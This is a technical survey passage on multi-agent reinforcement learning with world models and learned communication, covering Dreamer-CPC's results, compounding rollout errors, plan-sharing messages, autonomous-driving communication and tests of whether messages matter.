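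Agents might also use messages in training and do without them afterwards. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, tested this with an extension of MAMBA on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. The agents always learned and imagined with messages. On a four-legged robot with four agents, reward was 1,657 when they then acted without messages and 1,574 when they kept them. With two agents, it was 1,491 without messages and 1,836 with them, a gap smaller than the spread between runs. But on a two-legged robot with two agents, reward fell from 2,527 with messages to 982 without, and the three runs without messages varied enormously. So a policy trained with messages may come to depend on them, and it is hard to tell in advance whether it will.

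### Observer

Takayama and colleagues tested Dreamer-CPC on two tasks, running each method ten times per task. They report interquartile means, which are averages over the middle half of the runs.

In Observer, one agent sees which cell of a four-by-four grid hides a reward. It can't move and never earns anything. The other agent sees only its own cell and can move in four directions, stay still or dig. Digging in the right cell gives a reward of 1, and every other action gives -0.01. An episode lasts 200 steps.

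| | Observer: return | Observer: rewards found | CatchApple: return | CatchApple: objects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, shared observations | 53.63 | 55.1 | 38.21 | 42.8 |
| Dreamer-CPC, four 5-way messages | 39.85 | 41.4 | 28.53 | 33.2 |
| Dreamer-CPC, one 20-way message | 19.72 | 21.5 | 20.47 | 25.2 |
| IPPO-CPC, better message format | 7.31 | 9.2 | 5.52 | 10.4 |
| Dreamer, no communication | 0.48 | 2.5 | 5.93 | 10.8 |
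| IPPO, no communication | 1.74 | 3.7 | 4.66 | 9.6 |

The counts can be calculated from the returns because every step earns either 1 or −0.01. An Observer agent that finds $N$ rewards in 200 steps scores $N - 0.01(200 - N) = 1.01N - 2$. Over the 500 steps of CatchApple, the score is $1.01N - 5$.

To judge the scores, we need to know the most that an informed agent could earn, which depends on what happens after a successful dig. Takayama and colleagues don't say, so assume that a new reward appears immediately in a random cell. (If it stayed put, an informed agent could dig at every step and earn nearly 200.) Two random cells are 1.25 rows and 1.25 columns apart on average, so the mean walk is 2.5 steps and the dig makes 3.5. In 200 steps the agent finds about 57 rewards and earns

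$$\frac{200}{3.5} \times (1 - 2.5 \times 0.01) \approx 55.7$$

The agents with shared observations reached 96% of this, so they had almost solved the task.

Dreamer-CPC's agents can't quite match them, because messages take effect a step late. After each dig, the moving agent has to take one step before it knows where the new reward is. If it wastes that step, each reward takes 4.5 steps and the best score is about 43. If it uses the step to move towards the middle of the grid, from where the average walk is shorter, the best score is about 47. The delay accounts for roughly half the gap between 53.63 and 39.85.

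Capacity doesn't explain why one 20-way message did so much worse than four 5-way messages. Naming one of 16 cells takes 4 bits, and a 20-way message carries $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$. The sender can also repeat itself until the other agent digs. A working code may be easier to learn with four 5-way symbols. Suppose each cell starts out with a random message. Four 5-way symbols allow 625 messages, and all 16 cells get different ones about 82% of the time. With 20 messages, this happens about once in 6,500 tries, so in almost every run some cells start out sharing a message and training has to separate them. Some runs probably separated them much better than others, since the 95% confidence interval for the 20-way message is 8.48 to 25.35.

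A silent agent could score much higher than the 0.48 reported without communication. If it had a memory, it could walk round the grid in a loop, digging in every cell. It would find a reward every 17 steps on average and score about 9.9. The silent Dreamer agents didn't learn to do this, and even IPPO-CPC, which had messages, scored less than that. Compared with good silent play, the messages in Dreamer-CPC's better format add about 30 points, not the 39 in the table. The 20-way message adds about 10, and its confidence interval includes zero gain.

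### CatchApple

Both memory and messages are useful in CatchApple. The object starts in a random column of an eight-by-eight area and falls one row per step. If it drifts sideways, it bounces off the side edges. In one row, the watcher gets only a signal that the object is hidden. The catcher earns 1 if it is in the object's column when the object reaches the lowest row, and −0.01 on all other steps. The next object appears immediately, and an episode lasts 500 steps.

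Here the silent agents did about as well as they could. If the object turns back when it reaches an edge column, 4 of the 24 combinations of starting column and direction end in each of the two middle columns. A catcher that stands in one of those columns therefore catches a sixth of the objects. With eight steps per object, this gives 10.4 catches and a return of 5.5. Silent Dreamer scored 5.93 and IPPO-CPC 5.52, so messages gave IPPO-CPC's catcher no measurable benefit.

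Dreamer-CPC caught about 53% of the objects with four 5-way messages and 40% with one 20-way message. Message capacity may matter more in this task than in Observer. The watcher can see 65 different things (64 positions and the hidden signal), and naming one takes about 6 bits, more than a 20-way message can carry. But the catcher needs only the landing column, which takes 3 bits, so a watcher that sent a predicted landing column instead of a position could have fit it in one 20-way message.

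Sharing observations led to 68%, which is probably well short of the best possible. Only about 13% of objects land five or more columns from where the previous one landed, so a catcher that knew the landing column early could reach most objects. The shared-observation control is therefore a reference level in CatchApple, while in Observer it is close to the best possible result.

### How much the world model contributes

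Takayama and colleagues stress that Dreamer-CPC's messages draw on the history in its world model, whereas IPPO-CPC's messages describe only the current observation. They report that Dreamer-CPC earned four to five times IPPO-CPC's return in CatchApple. Measured in objects caught, the ratio is about three. These results are consistent with history-based messages helping, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate that effect.

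In Observer, the sender's current observation contains everything the other agent needs, so memory in the messages can't explain why Dreamer-CPC scored 39.85 and IPPO-CPC 7.31. IPPO-CPC did learn to communicate in Yoshida and Taniguchi's Observer experiment, where it trained for three million steps with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Most of the gap probably arises because PPO needs far more real experience than a policy trained in imagination. In CatchApple, a watcher without memory could also have helped by sending the object's current column. A catcher that followed it would have caught many of the objects that fall straight down, which are a third of the total, yet IPPO-CPC did no better than standing still.

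A fairer test would give Dreamer agents messages that depend only on the current observation and leave everything else the same. If these agents matched Dreamer-CPC in Observer but fell behind in CatchApple, the history in Dreamer-CPC's messages would explain the gap.

Takayama and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two agents, designed the tasks themselves, and didn't analyse what the messages contain. So nobody knows whether the watcher sends the object's position, its direction or its landing column. The tasks are also easy in one respect, because the sender only has to send messages. In a team where every agent moves, each agent's model would also have to predict the others' actions, which change during training.

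### Errors that grow along the rollout

A model imagines a future by feeding each prediction into the next, so small errors accumulate. Suppose the model gets an agent's next state right 98% of the time and the errors are independent. A 15-step imagined future is then right at every step about 74% of the time for one agent. For a team of four, all four futures are right only about 30% of the time. Real errors vary in size and sometimes cancel, but messages can also spread them, because an agent that imagines the wrong state sends a message about it to everyone else. Deihim and colleagues warn that a rollout length that works for one agent often doesn't work for several.

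Shmueli and Shperberg have since measured such errors by extending MAMBA to predict both a reward and a cost, such as the number of units the team loses in a StarCraft battle. They compared imagined and real costs over 14 steps in 18 training runs, and the model underestimated the cost in 17. Its estimate was 33% too low on the StarCraft map 8m, when the target was no losses, and 35% too low on the two-legged robot. On 8m, the part of the network that predicts cost from a state was off by less than 1%, so the model was probably wrong about which states the team would reach. Its policies therefore trained in an imagined environment that was safer than the real one.

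They also derived a limit on the gap between imagined and real cost. With their discount factor of 0.99,

$$|\text{gap}| \le 13.1\, \epsilon_c + 83.2\, c_{\max}\, \epsilon_P$$

where $\epsilon_c$ is the average error in the predicted cost of a given state, $c_{\max}$ is the size of the range in which one step's cost can lie, and $\epsilon_P$ is the average error in the predicted next state, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors about the next state weigh more because they affect every later step. For a team, $\epsilon_P$ is the sum of the agents' separate errors plus a term for links between their states that a model can't capture if it samples each agent's state independently. MAMBA samples this way, and so does Dreamer-CPC.

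The limit is rarely useful in practice. The gap can't exceed $13.1\, c_{\max}$, and the formula gives a limit higher than that once $\epsilon_P$ is above 0.16. Eight agents with an error of 0.02 each reach that threshold. A builder therefore has to measure the gap by comparing imagined episodes with real ones.

Training in imagination can still help despite such errors. A version of MAPPO that accounts for costs needed a median of 20 times as many real steps to match the extended MAMBA's costs and win rates on SMAC. Shmueli and Shperberg recommend using real episodes to decide how heavily to penalise cost. On 8m, this gave average losses of 2.05 units, compared with 2.49 when using imagined episodes, but the difference is about the size of the spread between runs.

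The errors may be larger for continuous movement. *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes some of MARIE's designers, compares imagined and real motion on a four-legged robot with two agents. The robot's body became visibly distorted in the futures imagined by both MAMBA and MARIE, in some cases after only four steps. DIMA, the paper's new model, stayed close to the real motion for all 15 steps. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but DIMA also earned higher rewards on some of the two-legged robot tasks, where MAMBA and MARIE did no better than methods without a world model. DIMA predicts the state of the whole environment, so it needs the true state in training, which agents that learn separately don't have.

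Shorter futures limit the damage, but they also leave out the delayed consequences of an action. Wang and colleagues tried futures of 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps on eight SMAC scenarios. For both their own system and MARIE, win rates generally rose up to 15 steps, with smaller gains at 20, which they attributed to growing errors. They chose 15, which is a reasonable starting point for SMAC, but the best length depends on how good the model is.

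*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking whether a model that is accurate for one step drifts over many. If it does, the book recommends either shortening the imagined futures or penalising uncertainty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) says several such remedies help but none removes the problem. For agents that exchange messages, the builder can run the check twice from the same recorded moment, replaying the recorded actions each time. The agents base their messages on their imagined states in the first run and on the recorded observations in the second. If the receiver's predictions are much better in the second run, the sender's model is the one to improve.

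### Old behaviour in the replay data

World models train on stored episodes, and in the older ones teammates behave in ways they no longer do. Dreamer-CPC avoids part of this problem by storing observations, actions and rewards but no messages. The agents regenerate the messages with their current networks every time they train, so a receiver never trains on outdated ones. But the recorded actions, and their effects on what the other agents saw, still reflect old behavior. Observer and CatchApple hardly test this remaining problem, because the rewarded agent's only teammate can't act.

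The best evidence on outdated behaviour comes from MATWM, which trains its world model mainly on recent episodes. When Deihim and colleagues sampled all stored episodes equally instead, the win rate fell from 83% to 74% on 3m, from 65% to 52% on 8m and from 74% to 59% on a scenario with a swarm of exploding enemies. Performance also fell on all four image-based games in the same test. With four runs per setting, any one drop could be chance, but it is unlikely that all seven are. Deihim and colleagues think recent data matter most where agents take a long time to find a winning strategy, because the store then fills with poor play.

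*Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines single robots whose dynamics change during training, for example because a motor is damaged. Outdated data can slow a robot's adaptation, but discarding them can lose information that still applies. Whether to keep them depends on how large the change is and on how reliably the data's age indicates how outdated they are. In a team, the dynamics each agent faces change because its teammates are learning. Early in training the teammates' behaviour changes quickly and old episodes are misleading, but later it settles and keeping more of them does less harm. MATWM favours recent episodes equally strongly throughout training, so it can't adjust to this change.

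Even a model that keeps up with its teammates learns only about those teammates. Wang and colleagues replaced one agent in a trained SMAC team with an agent from a different training run. After a little further training, teams built on MARIE won a median of about 26% of their battles, averaged over eight scenarios, while teams built on MetaMind won about 63%. Nomura's system coordinated badly after a swap because the new agent used a different code. Dreamer-CPC's agents also develop their code with one partner, so a replacement would probably have to learn the code before the team could imagine or act together.

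## Sending plans instead of present states

Dreamer-CPC's agents imagine the future only in training. While acting, they send messages describing what they currently see and remember. MAMBA's messages also leave out the future. Shmueli and Shperberg note that agents in their extension of MAMBA send their previous action and latent state, so teammates learn what an agent did and believed but not what it is about to do. An agent that keeps its world model running could also roll it forward at every step and send the others a plan.

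### Two agents at a doorway

Two agents stand on opposite sides of a doorway that lets one through at a time. Each can go or wait. The team earns 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait and −1 if they collide. Both agents run the same policy, and the scene looks the same from either side, so exchanging positions doesn't help them choose different actions. Each goes with the same probability $p$, and the expected reward is

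$$2p(1-p) - p^2 = 2p - 3p^2$$

which is never more than 1/3, reached at $p = 1/3$.

Suppose each agent first draws a plan, "go" or "wait" with equal probability, and sends it. Half the time the plans differ, and the agents carry them out and earn 1. When the plans match, each agent falls back on going with probability 1/3, for an average reward of 1/3. The overall average reward rises to $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$.

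The plans help because each contains a random choice that the positions don't reveal. If the agents sent only their probabilities of going, their messages would be the same and the tie would remain. A fixed rule such as "the agent on the left goes first" would also work, but the agents would have to learn a rule for every kind of encounter.

### From an imagined future to a message

An agent can make a plan message by running imagination while it acts.

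1. The agent imagines $H$ steps ahead from its current latent state, which gives a trajectory $\tau^i_t$.
2. A small network compresses the trajectory into a message, $m^i_t = g(\tau^i_t)$.
3. The receiver's policy takes the message as an extra input: $a^j \sim \pi^j(a^j \mid h^j, z^j, m^i)$.

The rollout has to use the agent's own policy, because a trajectory under any other policy would contain actions that the agent isn't going to take.

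In MACI, an early system published by Pretorius and colleagues in 2020, agents share imagined trajectories with all their teammates. According to the survey *Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the communication channel is differentiable, so the encoder and the dynamics model can train together end to end. But each agent's model takes in only that agent's own action, so it doesn't account for what teammates are about to do.

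Intention Sharing, from Kim, Park and Sung (2021), in *Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adds a network that guesses the teammates' actions $\hat a^{-i}_t$ from agent $i$'s observation. A second network then predicts how the observation will change:

$$\hat o^i_{t+1} = o^i_t + f(o^i_t, a^i_t, \hat a^{-i}_t)$$

The agent feeds the predicted observation to its own policy to get its next action, then repeats the prediction until the trajectory covers the present step and four future ones. The message is a weighted average of these five steps and has only three to five numbers. The weights depend on the messages the agent has just received. Both prediction networks train on what really happened next, and gradients from the other agents' policies train the averaging weights.

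Kim and colleagues included two controls that help show where the gain comes from. In one, agents sent their last observation and action. They did about as well as agents with no channel, probably because they could already see one another's positions. In the other, agents used their own imagined trajectory as an extra input but sent nothing. They did worse than agents that shared it, so looking ahead doesn't explain the whole gain. Intention Sharing helped most when four predators had to hunt in pairs, a task where messages trained on past and present observations gave no benefit.

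The weights show how much of a plan is about the future. In a three-predator task where everyone could see everything, the present step had an average weight of 0.33 and the last imagined step 0.20. When predators could see only nearby teammates, the last step fell to 0.14 and the first imagined step rose from 0.18 to 0.22. How the plan was compressed also mattered. When Kim's team replaced the learned weights with a plain average, four predators learned faster than they did without messages but reached about the same final performance.

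### Plans against a learned code

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025) compared plan messages with a code that agents learn from scratch. Two agents move around a square grid with two goals, and they succeed when each stands on a different goal. Success earns a reward of 1, standing on the same goal brings a penalty of 0.1, and every step brings a penalty of 0.01. An agent knows its own coordinates but sees its teammate and the goals only when they are close. Its policy takes the last four observations as input, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

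In the learned direct protocol, each agent's network outputs an action and one bit, which the teammate reads at the next step. The agents learn what the bit means from reward alone.

The other method, Intention Communication, has a trajectory-generation module that encodes the agent's observations and the last message it received into a state of 64 numbers. The policy samples an action from this state, and a small network predicts the next state from the state and the action. After three such steps, an attention layer summarises the predicted states, and eight output layers each choose one of eight symbols, so the message can carry up to $8 \times \log_2 8 = 24$ bits.

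Hill's team first tested only the learned protocol, on a 6×6 grid. Its agents succeeded 89.4% of the time when they could see everything and 31.9% when they could see only three cells away. Replacing every message with a constant lowered these rates by only 0.8 and 1.6 points, so the transmitted bit helped little. The main comparison used larger grids and limited sight to two cells. A 15×15 grid has about 26 times as many possible arrangements of agents and goals as a 10×10 grid.

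| | 10×10 grid | 15×15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Learned direct protocol | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Intention Communication | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The plan messages lead by 69 points on the smaller grid and 84 on the larger one, but these large gaps don't measure the value of plans.

The silent agents should have done much better. If an agent sees a five-by-five square around itself, a loop of 20 steps lets it see every cell of the 10×10 grid. Two silent agents could each walk this loop, pass any goal with a teammate on it and stop at the first free one, and they would solve nearly every episode well within 200 steps. The loop needs no long memory, since an agent knows its coordinates. The score of 0.0% therefore means that the silent agents failed to learn, and a failure to learn may also explain much of the learned protocol's shortfall.

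The winning method also differs from the learned protocol in several ways. Hill's team designed the rollout, its three-step length, the attention layer and the message format, and left only the meaning of the symbols to training. The larger message can't fully explain the better results, because the learned protocol almost always failed to reach even 1% success when Hill and colleagues gave it more symbols, or symbols with more options. But they didn't test the new message network without the rollout. Feeding it the agent's present state while keeping the eight symbols would show whether plan content matters or whether the network is simply easier to train.

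The messages may not contain plans. Kim's networks learn to match real future observations, but Hill's team describes only a reward-based loss, which doesn't train the predicted states to resemble the states that follow. The agent also samples its real action separately from the first action in its imagined trajectory. At the doorway, an agent that chose between going and waiting with even odds each time would send "go" but then wait in a quarter of cases. The experiment is good evidence that a structured message network can make communication much easier to learn, but weak evidence that sending plans is better than describing the present.

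### When the receiver acts on the plan

Even an honest plan can become false, because the sender also receives plans and may change its own in response. Suppose each agent at the doorway trusts the other's plan, going if the other plans to wait and waiting if the other plans to go. If the plans differ, one agent goes and the other waits. If both planned to wait, both now go and collide, and if both planned to go, both wait. The average reward is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$, which is worse than the 1/3 they could earn without plans.

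Liu, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest*, call this message deceiving, although nobody intends to deceive. They define it as a mismatch between the planned actions $\tilde a^1, \tilde a^2$ and the final actions $a^1, a^2$. It can do harm when

$$Q(a^1, a^2) < Q(\tilde a^1, \tilde a^2)$$

where $Q$ is the value of a joint action to the team. When both agents at the doorway planned to wait, the planned actions were worth 0 and the final ones −1.

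They solve this by sending plans in only one direction. A leader commits to an action and sends it to a follower, which then chooses its own action in response. At the doorway this always earns 1. For larger teams, a network learns from the agents' observations which agents depend on which others and arranges the agents in one or more trees, so that each agent receives the decisions of the leaders above it.

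Liu and colleagues tested this with eight predators that each saw a small part of a 10×10 grid. Two neighbouring predators that tried to catch a prey together earned a reward of 10, and a predator that tried alone cost the team a penalty. Kim's Intention Sharing failed at this task, while the leader-follower trees learned it at every penalty tested. With a penalty of 2.25, agents that exchanged plans in both directions failed. Agents that passed plans along a fixed line succeeded, but scored slightly lower than the trees. So sending plans in only one direction seems to matter more than exactly who leads.

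*Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ordering and gives each robot its own world model. The first robot tries out many action sequences in its model and picks a good one. It sends its planned actions and predicted trajectory to the second robot, which plans around them, and so on. In a simulated task much like the doorway, four-legged robots had to get through a narrow gate quickly without colliding. Their success rate reached nearly 100% early in training, well above that of MARIE and three methods without a world model.

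Planning in order takes time, since the last robot has to wait for all the others. If each one needs 10 milliseconds to plan, a team of 20 needs 200 milliseconds per decision. Liu's team limits the depth of its trees for this reason, but found that overly shallow trees lose the benefit. The leader also can't adjust to a follower's problems until the next decision.

Agents can instead exchange plans several times before anyone moves. In *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), on finding paths for many agents at once, each agent broadcasts its intended action, receives its neighbours' and revises its own over several rounds. At the doorway, suppose the agents keep plans that differ and redraw plans that match. After $r$ rounds the plans still match with probability $1/2^r$, so with the same fallback the average reward is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2^r}$, or about 0.92 after three rounds.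 This needs no leader, but the agents have to exchange messages in every round and know when to stop revising.

### Cars that send their routes

CALL, a system for driving, sends a plan that the sender is less likely to abandon. Wang, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving*, give each car a DreamerV3 model that works on a map of the road seen from above. Every tenth of a second a car can send three things:

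- its memory $h$, which has 2,048 numbers and takes 8,192 bytes;
- its random state $z$, which takes 160 bits, or 20 bytes, as in MAMBA;
- its waypoints, the points on the road that it means to drive through, at 14 bits each.

The receiver runs the sender's $h$ and $z$ through its own decoder to recover the sender's map, then adds that map and the sender's waypoints to its own. A car hidden behind a truck can then appear on the receiver's map. This works only if all the cars use the same encoder and decoder. When they differ, Wang and colleagues propose sending the maps themselves.

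The waypoints come from the driving simulator's planning module, not from an imagined rollout. They stay fixed for several steps, until the next replanning, while the world model chooses the steering and acceleration to follow them. A receiver can therefore rely on them for longer than on an imagined trajectory that changes at every step.

To decide which cars to listen to, each car compares its recent predictions of latent states and waypoints with what it then observed. If the error is above a threshold, it extends its communication range by 5 metres, so four bad predictions in a row would take it from 20 metres to 40. The rule as described never shortens the range. It also selects cars only by distance, so it treats a car on a parallel road the same as one about to merge. And it would extend the range even when the errors come from a weak model and no message could help.

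With a limited range, the amount of data a car receives depends on how crowded the nearby road is, not on the size of the fleet. If each of 230 cars listened to all the others, each would receive about 1.9 megabytes every tenth of a second, and the fleet would have $230 \times 229 = 52{,}670$ links. CALL averaged 0.106 megabytes per tenth of a second, equivalent to packets from about 13 cars. Wang's team compares this with 5.417 megabytes for sharing with everyone, which is 51 times as much. The packet sizes suggest that listening to fewer cars accounts for a factor of about 18, and the rest presumably comes from sending compressed states instead of bulkier data. The memory $h$ makes up over 99% of each packet, but nobody tested whether the cars need it.

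Wang's team tested a car on a busy stretch of road over 15,000 steps.

| What the car receives | Waypoints reached | Average time to collision | Steps in collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full observation of the traffic | 80% | 2.23 | 0.59% |
| Nearby cars' latent states and waypoints (CALL) | 87% | 2.85 | 0.28% |
| Nearby cars' latent states only | 52% | 1.52 | 0.63% |

(A longer time to collision is safer.) Adding plans to states raised the share of waypoints reached from 52% to 87%. Sharing also raised the accuracy of the model's predictions 30 steps ahead from 63% to 80%. CALL's lead over full observation is less certain. Wang's team suggests that the full view contains distracting detail, and CALL did learn faster in training, but both reached similar returns in a separate evaluation. The collision rates correspond to about 42 collision steps for CALL and 89 for full observation, which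 could be just a few crashes if each lasts many steps. The scores also describe one car in traffic, so they don't show what would happen if many learning cars kept revising their routes in response to one another.

*IntNet* (Parada, Yu and Angeloudis, 2026), by contrast, learns which links to use. Cars first exchange encoded observations and the action probabilities from their previous step, then send predicted action probabilities for the next two steps. A scheduler chooses the links for each exchange, and an attention network weighs the messages that arrive. The scheduler trains together with the driving policy, so it can learn to ignore a nearby car that doesn't matter. On simulated highways, merges and intersections, *IntNet* had fewer collisions than other communication methods and used up to 60% less communication. The receiver can also tell from the probabilities how sure the sender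 is, which it couldn't from a single planned action, but the probabilities wouldn't break the tie at the doorway.

### State, plan or both

Wang's team also derived a limit on a car's prediction error that separates the two kinds of message. Roughly, for a prediction $k$ steps ahead, it contains the terms

$$N\,\mathcal{E}_x + 2k B\,\mathcal{E}_P$$

where $\mathcal{E}_x$ is the error in what the car knows about the present, $\mathcal{E}_P$ is the error in its model of how the world changes, and $N$ and $B$ are constants. Other cars' states reduce the first error, and their plans reduce the second, because part of how the world changes is what other drivers decide. The second term has a factor of $k$, so plans should matter more to agents that look further ahead. The limit is too loose to say how much more.

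If the receiver lacks a fact that the sender has, the message should contain the sender's state. The watcher in CatchApple has only one action, so it has no intentions to share. It could still roll its model forward and send the column where the object will land, which takes fewer bits than the object's position. The receiver could make this forecast of the world false only if its actions change the object's path.

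Agents that already see the same scene, like those at the doorway, gain little from sending each other their present states. They should send plans instead, but only if one of them commits to its plan or there is time for several rounds of messages. Otherwise, a fixed rule about who goes first is safer and requires no messages.

Cars in traffic need to share both what they see and what they plan to do, because they block one another's view and compete for the same stretch of road. A plan should extend only as far as the sender can keep to it, and should also be short because model errors build up along a rollout. But it must cover more time than its message takes to arrive, or it will be out of date when received. A builder can find a workable length by logging each planned action next to the action the agent took, and cutting the plan at the step where the two stop matching.

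## Testing whether the messages matter

A team with a message channel can outscore a team without one for reasons unrelated to the messages. It may have larger networks or a policy that is better for some other reason, or the silent team may have trained badly. To rule these out, an assessor must first choose what to compare the team with.

### 1. Train the controls

The no-communication control provides the baseline. Its networks should be the same size as those of the team under test, because extra parameters may help by themselves. One way to do this is to keep the channel but replace every message with random symbols throughout training. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents this way on small two-player games. With two actions per player, the agents earned 1.42 with scrambled messages and 1.43 with real ones, so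 the messages had not helped. Nomura and colleagues used a similar control, their silent pair, whose agents still inferred messages but used only their own.

The shared-observation control gives the reference level. With both in place, an assessor can calculate how much of the gap the messages close:

$$G = \frac{R_{\text{messages}} - R_{\text{silent}}}{R_{\text{shared}} - R_{\text{silent}}}$$

Here $R$ is each team's average return. By this measure, Dreamer-CPC closed 74% of the gap in Observer, or 68% if the floor is the return of 9.9 that a silent agent could earn by walking in a loop. The silent control measures how well the agents learned to do without messages, which may be much worse than they could have done. Comparing it with a simple hand-written silent policy is an easy way to check. The shared-observation control isn't a strict upper limit, since extra inputs can slow learning.

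*HiComm* (2026) uses the same floor and ceiling, and also compares how much information each receiver gets per episode when methods perform equally well. This second comparison matters because a team can match the ceiling by sending everything.

The third control is a channel trained on reward. Yoshida and Taniguchi included one that treated messages as actions. Takayama and colleagues didn't include one, so their Dreamer-CPC results show that messages help, but not that prediction trains them better than reward does inside a world model. If the agents train centrally, the control should also get gradients through the channel, because learning messages by trial and error is the weakest form of reward training.

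The wrong baseline can make messages look more useful than they are. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) compares an agent that communicates with a plain language-model agent and with a baseline that doesn't communicate. When both teammates could see everything, the communicating agent consistently beat the plain agent but performed about as well as the non-communicating baseline in most conditions, so most of its lead over the plain agent must have come from other parts of the design. When each teammate saw only part of the scene, it clearly beat both. Testing with full sight as well is a good check, because a gain from shared information should shrink when there is less to share.

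### 2. Disrupt the channel

The next test is to corrupt the trained agents' messages. Yoshida and Taniguchi did this over 100 trials in both the bandit and Observer, replacing each message with a random one in one condition and with zeros in the other. Performance dropped significantly in both conditions, so the trained agents were using the channel.

The size of such a drop is harder to interpret. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those in training, and may fail on a blank message even if the real messages contained nothing useful. Yoshida and Taniguchi's agents send each message as a row of zeros with a single 1, so the policy never saw an all-zero row in training.

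Random messages can mislead a receiver because they look normal and it has learned to trust them. Suppose the state in the bandit is LEFT 90% of the time. An uninformed agent with a working channel always chooses correctly and earns 1. If the messages become random and point to each side equally often, the agent is right half the time and earns 0.45. But an agent trained without messages would always choose LEFT and earn 0.89. Disrupting the channel therefore makes the messages appear to be worth 0.55, when they add only 0.11 over training without them.

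Agents that always trained with messages had no reason to learn to act without them, so Lowe and colleagues recommend training each method from scratch with and without the channel. The disruption test is still useful when performance drops only slightly, because a small drop is fairly good evidence that the receiver ignores the channel, at least in the situations tested. Hill's team saw such a drop when they replaced every message with a constant.

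A gentler disruption is to feed the receiver real messages recorded at the same time step of another episode. These have the usual form and frequency, so most of the drop in performance comes from their describing the wrong situation. Nomura and colleagues could run an even cleaner test because their agents infer a message of their own as well as receiving one. With the exchange switched off, each policy still got a familiar kind of input, which may be one reason the drop was usually small.

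### 3. Check both ends of the channel

Lowe and colleagues separate two things that communication requires, either of which can occur without the other. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observed or what it does. Positive listening means that a message changes how the receiver behaves.

Signalling is easier to measure. A common score, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action. Lowe and colleagues tested it on games in which two agents see each other's payoff tables, exchange symbols and then act at the same time. The payoffs change at random every round, so the agents have nothing to communicate except what they intend to do.

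One agent seemed to announce its next move. With two actions per player, speaker consistency was 0.202, against about 0.001 for random messages. But it was 0.198 when the agents had trained with scrambled messages, which couldn't have influenced any agent.

The cause was that one network produced both the action and the message. Its last layer had to separate the situations that called for different actions, so any message computed from that layer tends to differ between those situations too. The score was still 0.171 when Lowe and colleagues never trained the message output, and it fell to 0.028 when they used separate networks for actions and messages. Agents that compute messages from the same latent state their policy uses, as Dreamer-CPC's do, could show the same false signal. Representational similarity analysis also measures signalling, and in Nomura's drawing task the pair that scored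 best on it didn't coordinate best.

To measure listening, an assessor has to intervene. The assessor holds a situation fixed, feeds the receiver each possible message in turn and records how its action probabilities change. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting score the causal influence of communication. For one situation it is the mutual information

$$I(m; a) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m) \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid m)}{p(a)}$$

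where $p(m)$ is how often the sender would send $m$ in that situation.

Suppose there are two equally likely messages. After the first, the receiver goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. After the second, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. Averaged over the messages, it goes left with probability 0.55 and right with probability 0.45. The first message contributes

$$0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.45} \approx 0.42$$

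and the second contributes

$$0.2 \log_2 \frac{0.2}{0.55} + 0.8 \log_2 \frac{0.8}{0.45} \approx 0.37$$

so the average is about 0.40 bits. A receiver that always obeyed would score 1 bit, and one that ignored the messages would score 0.

This score also has limits. The receiver above scores 0.40 bits even if the sender picks its messages by coin toss, so influence doesn't show that the receiver learned anything about what the sender saw. The score also depends on how often each message occurs. If the sender used the second message only 1% of the time, the same receiver would score 0.02 bits, although that message could be the warning that prevents a crash.

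Averaging over situations too early causes another error. Suppose the right response to a message depends on the payoffs, so that "I will go left" means the receiver should go left in half the rounds and right in the rest. A perfect listener then looks as if it ignores the message, because it goes left half the time after either message. An older score, instantaneous coordination, pools the rounds and gives 0 bits, whereas calculating it within each round gives 1 bit.

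Scores from different papers may not share a scale. In Lowe and colleagues' smallest games, a receiver that ignored messages scored 1.386, which is $\ln 4$ for a channel with four symbols, and their agents averaged only 1.408. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020), however, treats a score of 1.0 as extreme sensitivity to messages. Assessors need to know what a receiver that ignores messages would score before they can interpret a result.

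Some researchers measure listening without intervening. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a classifier to predict an agent's action from the messages it received, and treats high accuracy as a sign of strong listening. By that measure, agents in a four-agent hunting task listened to strings of bits almost as strongly as to continuous messages. But the classifier can also be accurate when the receiver ignores the message, if sender and receiver see the same prey. Comparing it with a classifier that reads only the receiver's own observations would show how much the message adds.

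A message may also matter later, even if it doesn't change the receiver's next action. In CatchApple, a catcher already in the right column will stay there whatever the watcher sends, but the message may still make it more certain. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey, defines listening broadly enough to include a receiver that processes a message and then disregards it. This kind of listening can be measured in agents with world models, because researchers can inspect their latent state.

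### 4. Check what the world model knows

A message can tell a receiver what to do without improving its model of the environment. To check whether that model represents more than the receiver sees, an assessor needs a simulator that records the environment's hidden state.

1. Record a set of episodes, including the true values of the variables the receiver can't see.
2. Replay the same episodes through the receiver's model and through the silent control's model.
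3. Freeze both models, and for each train a small network, called a probe, to predict one hidden variable from $(h^i_t, z^i_t)$.
4. Compare the probes' log loss on new episodes.
5. Repeat the comparison for states that the models imagine 5 and 15 steps ahead.

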